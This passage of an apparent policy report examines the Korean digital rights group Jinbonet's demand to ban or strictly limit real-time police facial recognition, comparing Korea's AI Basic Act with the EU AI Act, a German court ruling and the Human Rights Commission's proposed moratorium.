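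They support this objection with a German ruling. On 16 February 2023, the Federal Constitutional Court found that laws in Hesse and Hamburg gave the police too much freedom to analyse stored personal data automatically. According to Chang and colleagues, the court accepted that police often use old information as a lead in a new case. But software that combines large amounts of data can reveal much more about people, so the analysis further restricts their rights and needs its own justification. The German laws had set almost no limit beyond the aim of preventing crime. The police would need to show a specific danger, and should keep data from sources such as home surveillance and intercepted communications out of the analysis.

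The comparison suits the Korean data platform well. It is less direct for live face recognition, because the ruling concerned data the police had already stored. The ruling does not bind Korean courts, though Korean administrative law has roots in the continental European tradition and also recognises a right to control one's personal information.

German law only partly supports Jinbonet's position. Lee and colleagues describe how the Hamburg police used face recognition to search for suspects in images of violent protests at the 2017 G20 summit. The city's data protection authority ordered the police to delete the biometric database, but a court overturned the order. The appeal ended without a decision on the legal basis because the police had already deleted the database. The Korean airport case ended similarly a few years later.

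### Oversight of the police

Chang and colleagues describe a planning process that gives outsiders little influence. The police carry out their own human rights impact assessments and cite public surveys in support of their plans without including critical opinions. They barely publicise the hearings and release nothing about how they process data or design their algorithms.

The process is not wholly internal, however. By the same account, the National Science and Technology Advisory Council deliberates on each five-year plan, and the National Police Commission votes on the annual ones. Jinbonet's complaint is more persuasive when applied to what gets checked, because approving a plan to develop recognition software is different from examining the data behind it or cases where it misidentifies people. Jinbonet wants an independent body, established by law, that could examine the data and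 algorithms from the planning stage onwards and provide remedies when the police violate people's rights.

The group also worries about commercial motives, because the police want to promote a Korean security industry and support its exports. The first plan brought in 428.5 million won from technology transfers, little more than 1% of what the camera project cost, and exhibitions in 2023 led to export contracts worth 5.17 billion won. These sums are too small to suggest that profit drove the first plan. The second plan is more ambitious and includes a proposed law to promote the industry. Jinbonet fears that companies selling surveillance products will have more say than the people on camera in what the police develop.

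## The demand for a ban or strict legal limits

Jinbonet wants a law that stops the police from identifying people in public by their faces or movements in real time, except in a few narrowly defined cases. The law would permit other biometric systems under strict control. The AI Basic Act contains no bans, so the National Assembly would have to amend it or pass a separate law.

### What Jinbonet would ban and what it would allow

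Jinbonet stated the demand most precisely in *인공지능 법안에 대한 시민사회 의견서* ("Civil society opinion on the AI bills"), which it submitted in October 2024 with the Institute for Digital Rights, the lawyers' group MINBYUN and the civic group PSPD. The four groups listed practices that the EU prohibits: social scoring, databases of faces scraped from the internet, real-time remote biometric identification and predictive policing. They asked whether Korea meant to permit such systems by failing to ban them.

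Only one of the eleven AI bills the groups reviewed had a clause on prohibited AI. That clause left the government to choose the banned systems by decree, but wrote broad exceptions into the statute. The groups wanted the statute to name each banned practice and allow only the exceptions that practice needed. They also wanted lawmakers to act early, because companies that had already built such systems would resist a ban. In their view, letting firms develop products that the state may later outlaw does not help the industry either.

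They would class other remote biometric identification as high-risk AI, along with systems used for crime prevention, investigation, prosecution and immigration control. A police search of recorded footage would presumably count as high-risk, since their list of banned practices covers only real-time identification. Developers of high-risk systems would have to keep technical documents and logs and check their training data. Organisations using the systems would have to monitor them, report accidents and carry out a human rights impact assessment, and breaches would lead to penalties.

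The groups also objected that most of the bills protected "users" of AI. When the police use AI to profile a suspect, the user is arguably the police, and the suspect may never learn that software was involved. The groups therefore wanted rights for everyone a system affects, including a right to complain to the authorities. They also wanted the regulator to be independent of the science ministry, which they considered too committed to promoting the industry.

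In their 2025 report, Chang and colleagues ask for further safeguards when public bodies use AI. They want people affected by a system, or groups representing them, to take part in its impact assessment. They also call for a specific legal basis even when AI is used for familiar tasks. Border officials have long checked identities, but the law should explicitly provide for it if officials start collecting new biometric data for these checks or profiling travellers to detect illegal immigration.

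The report's proposed public register might have made the most difference to the airport project, whose details took two and a half years to become public. The register would be harder to apply to the police. Chang and colleagues accept that some investigative techniques need to stay confidential, which is one reason they also want independent oversight.

### How the demand has changed

Jinbonet's earlier public statements emphasised control more than prohibition. In May 2021, 120 Korean civil society groups issued a declaration on AI policy. Oh's summary for APC lists their demands as a national supervision system, transparency and participation, risk assessment and control, and redress, and does not mention a ban.

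In January 2022, at the press conference on the airport project covered by 손, the Jinbonet activist Kim Min called face recognition one of the most dangerous AI technologies. Kim said that the EU prohibited its public use in principle, although this rule was then only a proposal. Kim demanded strict rules, including on who may use the technology.

In 2023 Jinbonet and other digital rights groups drafted an AI bill in response to a government-backed bill built on the principle of "allow first, regulate later". They presented their draft to a wider forum of activists and experts that November, but no lawmaker introduced it as an ordinary bill. In December 2024 the groups submitted a civil society bill as a petition, sponsored by the lawmaker Kim Nam-geun, but the Assembly passed the AI Basic Act just over three weeks later.

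By then the groups were asking for a ban with exceptions. The 2025 report makes its strongest criticism of the airport project, calling the aim of identifying and tracking people by their faces in public a human rights violation. But it presents the EU's exceptions without objecting to them, and neither it nor the 2024 opinion demands a ban with no exceptions. Jinbonet also does not seem to have made a moratorium its main demand, though the report cites the UN human rights chief's 2021 call for a moratorium on facial recognition that lacks legal controls.

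In December 2025 Jinbonet also signed *The government must accept the National Human Rights Commission of Korea's recommendations*, a joint statement on the draft decree for the AI Basic Act. The signatories supported the commission's view that systems banned abroad should at least count as high-impact AI in Korea. They probably asked for this rather than a ban because a decree cannot easily add a ban that the Act lacks.

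### The case for a ban and the case for exceptions

According to the 2025 report, residents cannot opt out of public services, and this applies even more strongly to streets and stations. Real-time recognition also intrudes mostly on people nobody is looking for.

The report also warns that people who feel watched may hold back from lawful activity, including protest. This effect is harder to measure, and the Asia Economy survey on how cameras affect behaviour covered only ordinary cameras. Someone who ignores a camera at a bus stop might still avoid a demonstration if software could identify everyone in the crowd. Police plans to record demonstrations with drones lend some support to this concern.

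The best argument against a ban is that facial recognition could help find missing people. If a small child wanders off in a crowded market, an hour can matter greatly, and most passers-by would probably accept a brief scan of their faces that left no record. Lee and colleagues favour safeguards over giving up the technology. It could also help police find a wanted murderer, though a false match could lead them to arrest the wrong person.

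A narrow exception would preserve most of this benefit. The police know which child they are looking for, so they can name the child in a court application and limit the search by place and time. In an emergency, they could start immediately and seek approval afterwards. Suspects are more difficult, because an exception for serious crimes would not let the police search for everyone on their wanted lists.

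Exceptions still leave a risk of wider use. To find a missing child quickly, a city needs cameras and software already set up to recognise faces, and the same equipment can search for anybody. Much therefore depends on the controls. Misuse is easier to detect if officers must obtain a warrant for each search and the system records every search. If the police can decide for themselves that a case is urgent, the exception could gradually become routine.

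### The Human Rights Commission's moratorium

The Human Rights Commission made a more cautious version of the argument on 25 January 2023, when it called for a halt to real-time face recognition. According to Cho's *Human Rights Commission*, the halt was to cover public institutions as well as public places, and the commission also urged the speaker of the National Assembly to promote a law addressing the human rights risks.

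The commission's reasons were close to Jinbonet's. It said the state could use large stores of facial data to track particular people, and that people who felt under suspicion might hesitate to exercise their rights of assembly and association. It did not want a permanent ban. Biometric Update's *South Korea privacy watchdog warns against public facial recognition deployments* reports that the commission's proposed law would allow only "exceptional and supplementary" use where the public interest required it. An independent expert body would first have to assess the effect on human rights.

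The commission's support carries weight because it is a state body, but Jinbonet has been involved in its wider work on AI. According to Oh, Jinbonet activists took part in research for the commission's 2022 AI guidelines and helped develop the impact assessment tool it released in May 2024.

The government does not appear to have published a reply to the recommendation and did not stop work on the technology. The police completed the trial of their recognition system in Anyang ten months later. In August 2023 the commission also told the Assembly to drop "allow first, regulate later" from the AI bill and to add human rights impact assessments. Chang and colleagues say that lawmakers ignored this opinion during their deliberations. The final Act left out the principle, but only requires operators of high-impact AI to "make efforts" to assess the impact.

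### How far the EU ban goes

Oh Byung-il often compares Korea with the EU. In *S. Korea*, a 2025 article in the business daily Hankyung, Sangeun Lee quotes Oh as saying that the EU AI Act "outright bans" systems with high human rights risks, such as face recognition in public spaces. Oh added that Korea's AI Basic Act "includes no prohibitions whatsoever".

The first half of this is too strong. Article 5 of the EU AI Act prohibits real-time remote biometric identification in publicly accessible spaces for law enforcement, and it makes exceptions for three purposes:

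- searching for missing people and for victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation
- preventing a specific and imminent threat to life, or a terrorist attack
- finding or identifying suspects in listed serious crimes that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years

Police can rely on these exceptions only if their member state has passed a law allowing the use, and a court or independent authority must normally approve each use in advance. In an urgent case, the police may start immediately but must request approval within 24 hours. If the court or authority refuses, they must stop and delete the results.

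The ban also does not cover searches of recorded footage, which the Act treats as high-risk, or private uses such as a shop scanning its customers, which fall mainly under data protection law. In March 2026, members of Germany's Left party tabled a parliamentary motion arguing that the EU Act leaves gaps in the protection of civil liberties (Vogtschmidt, Bünger and colleagues, 2026, *Für öffentliche Räume ohne automatisierte biometrische Erkennungssysteme*).

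Jinbonet's report is more accurate than Oh's remark. Chang and colleagues say the EU bans the practice "principally", meaning in principle, but allows limited exceptions with prior court approval.

Oh is right about the AI Basic Act, but other Korean law restricts face recognition. PIPA requires consent or a statute for processing face templates, although its exception for criminal investigations weakens that protection against the police. The main difference from the EU is that EU law limits what a national law may permit, while in Korea only the constitution does. The Assembly could therefore authorise continuous face recognition on every street, subject only to a challenge in the Constitutional Court.

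### What the AI Basic Act does

The AI Basic Act classifies the analysis of biometric information for criminal investigation or arrest as high-impact. This is the closest the Act comes to regulating the police camera project. Chang and colleagues say it is unclear whether the high-impact category also covers biometric analysis for other purposes. Using face recognition to look for missing people, or to trace patients as Bucheon planned, might fall outside it.

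Suppliers of high-impact AI must tell users in advance that a product uses it, and take measures to make it safe and reliable. A company could meet these requirements, document its software and put a person in charge of it, and still sell the police a system that scans everyone in a station.

The Act may also impose few duties on the police themselves. Shin & Kim explained in a February 2026 note that its duties fall on AI businesses, meaning those that develop AI or use it to provide products and services. According to Sangeun Lee, the draft decree treated hospitals that use AI for diagnosis and banks that use it to assess loans merely as users, with no duty to explain their decisions. If a police force that buys a camera system also counts as a user, most of the obligations would fall on the supplier.

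The government also interpreted the high-impact category narrowly. Sangeun Lee reports that the draft decree and its guidelines generally left out surveillance technology that does not directly endanger life or physical safety. Lee's example is a steelworks that used robotic patrol dogs, which critics saw as a way to monitor workers. Jinbonet's objections to public cameras mostly concern privacy and freedom of assembly, which a test based on physical danger largely does not cover.

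The commission's December 2025 opinion, summarised in the joint statement, would have closed some of these gaps. The commission wanted protection for "affected persons" and impact assessments that considered a system's purpose. It also wanted a new assessment before any major change of function, which could be useful if a city later switched on tracking in its intelligent CCTV.

### The security exemption and the fines

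The Act does not apply to AI used only for defence or national security. Chang and colleagues say the National Intelligence Service asked for this exemption, and they call it a "toxic provision" because of the agency's history of human rights violations and political interference. They would have preferred to keep such systems under the Act and pass special laws where necessary. The EU also exempts military and national security uses, so the comparison with Europe does not help Jinbonet here.

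The greater concern is who decides what counts as national security. The draft decree let the defence minister and the heads of the intelligence service and the police decide which systems were exempt. The commission wanted the National AI Strategy Committee, which advises on government policy, to consider these decisions. A camera network that looks for ordinary thieves should not qualify as "solely" for national security, but a police chief who could decide this alone would have an obvious conflict of interest.

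The science ministry has promised not to impose fines until at least January 2027, a year after the Act took effect. Even then, a supplier that neglects its high-impact duties will face a fine only if it disobeys an order to correct the problem. Seungmin Helen Lee puts the maximum fine at 30 million won, or about $20,000, in *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026). A company that breaks an EU ban can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

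### Why the government put promotion first

When it delayed the fines, the government said it would "prioritise promotion over regulation". It had earlier opposed a list of banned systems, arguing that only the EU had one and that bans could hold back the industry, according to Chang and colleagues. The science ministry also argued that AI was at too early a stage for more than minimal regulation.

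The National AI Strategy Committee and the ministry issued *대한민국 인공지능행동계획* ("Korea AI Action Plan") in February 2026. The plan describes AI as a key means of returning the economy to growth, aims to make Korea one of the world's top three AI powers, and lists regulatory reform among twelve areas of strategy.

Businesses have reasons to worry about compliance. Seungmin Helen Lee cites a December 2025 survey in which 98% of 101 Korean AI start-ups did not feel ready for the Act. But this worry is mainly about paperwork and unclear definitions. A ban on real-time identification by the police would affect few of these companies and would arguably be easier to follow than a vague duty to manage risk. The police and the science ministry have been trying to support firms that sell recognition systems to the state, and a ban would hurt those firms.

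The claim that only the EU had such bans also leaves out local rules, such as San Francisco's 2019 ban on police use of face recognition.

### Proposals since the Act took effect

Few of the many changes lawmakers have proposed to the AI Basic Act in 2026 concern surveillance. 안 (2026), in *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건*, counted nine amendment bills between 22 June and 3 August, on subjects such as AI agents, the labelling of AI-generated content and AI in personnel decisions. None of the bills 안 describes would ban biometric identification. The most relevant would require public bodies to review security before using AI and to control access to their systems, which could reduce leaks of footage but would not limit who may be identified.

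Two other proposals come closer to Jinbonet's demand for remedies. Digital Policy Alert's *Bill amending AI Basic Act to establish human rights protections* (2026) records a July bill that would add human rights and anti-discrimination standards. ZDNet Korea's *국회, 'AI기본사회법' 발의* (2026) reports that in September twelve lawmakers proposed a separate "AI Basic Society Act", which would give people the right to have AI decisions explained and reviewed. Such a right might help a person whom the police stopped after a false match, but it would do little for the thousands of others whose faces the software checked without producing any decision to review.

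Jinbonet and its allies have also taken up AI policy as a whole. In a press notice of January 2026, they objected that a draft of the action plan took for granted that companies could use personal information in its original form. They called for democratic control and a say for the people AI affects. In late March, civil society groups formed a wider coalition, AI Civil Action. Chang told the Heinrich Böll Foundation that it focused mainly on the AI Basic Act. Chang complained that the science ministry and its agencies were reviewing the Act's rights assessments internally, without consulting the Human Rights Commission.

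Some officials now acknowledge the risk more openly. Kumar (2026) reports in *EU, Korea call for stronger human rights safeguards in AI era* that Shin Hee-sun of the foreign ministry spoke about the dangers of AI-powered surveillance at a conference in Seoul on 4 December 2026. Korean and EU officials there called for stronger oversight and effective remedies, but Kumar reports no Korean commitment to a ban. The science ministry, not the foreign ministry, is responsible for the AI Basic Act.
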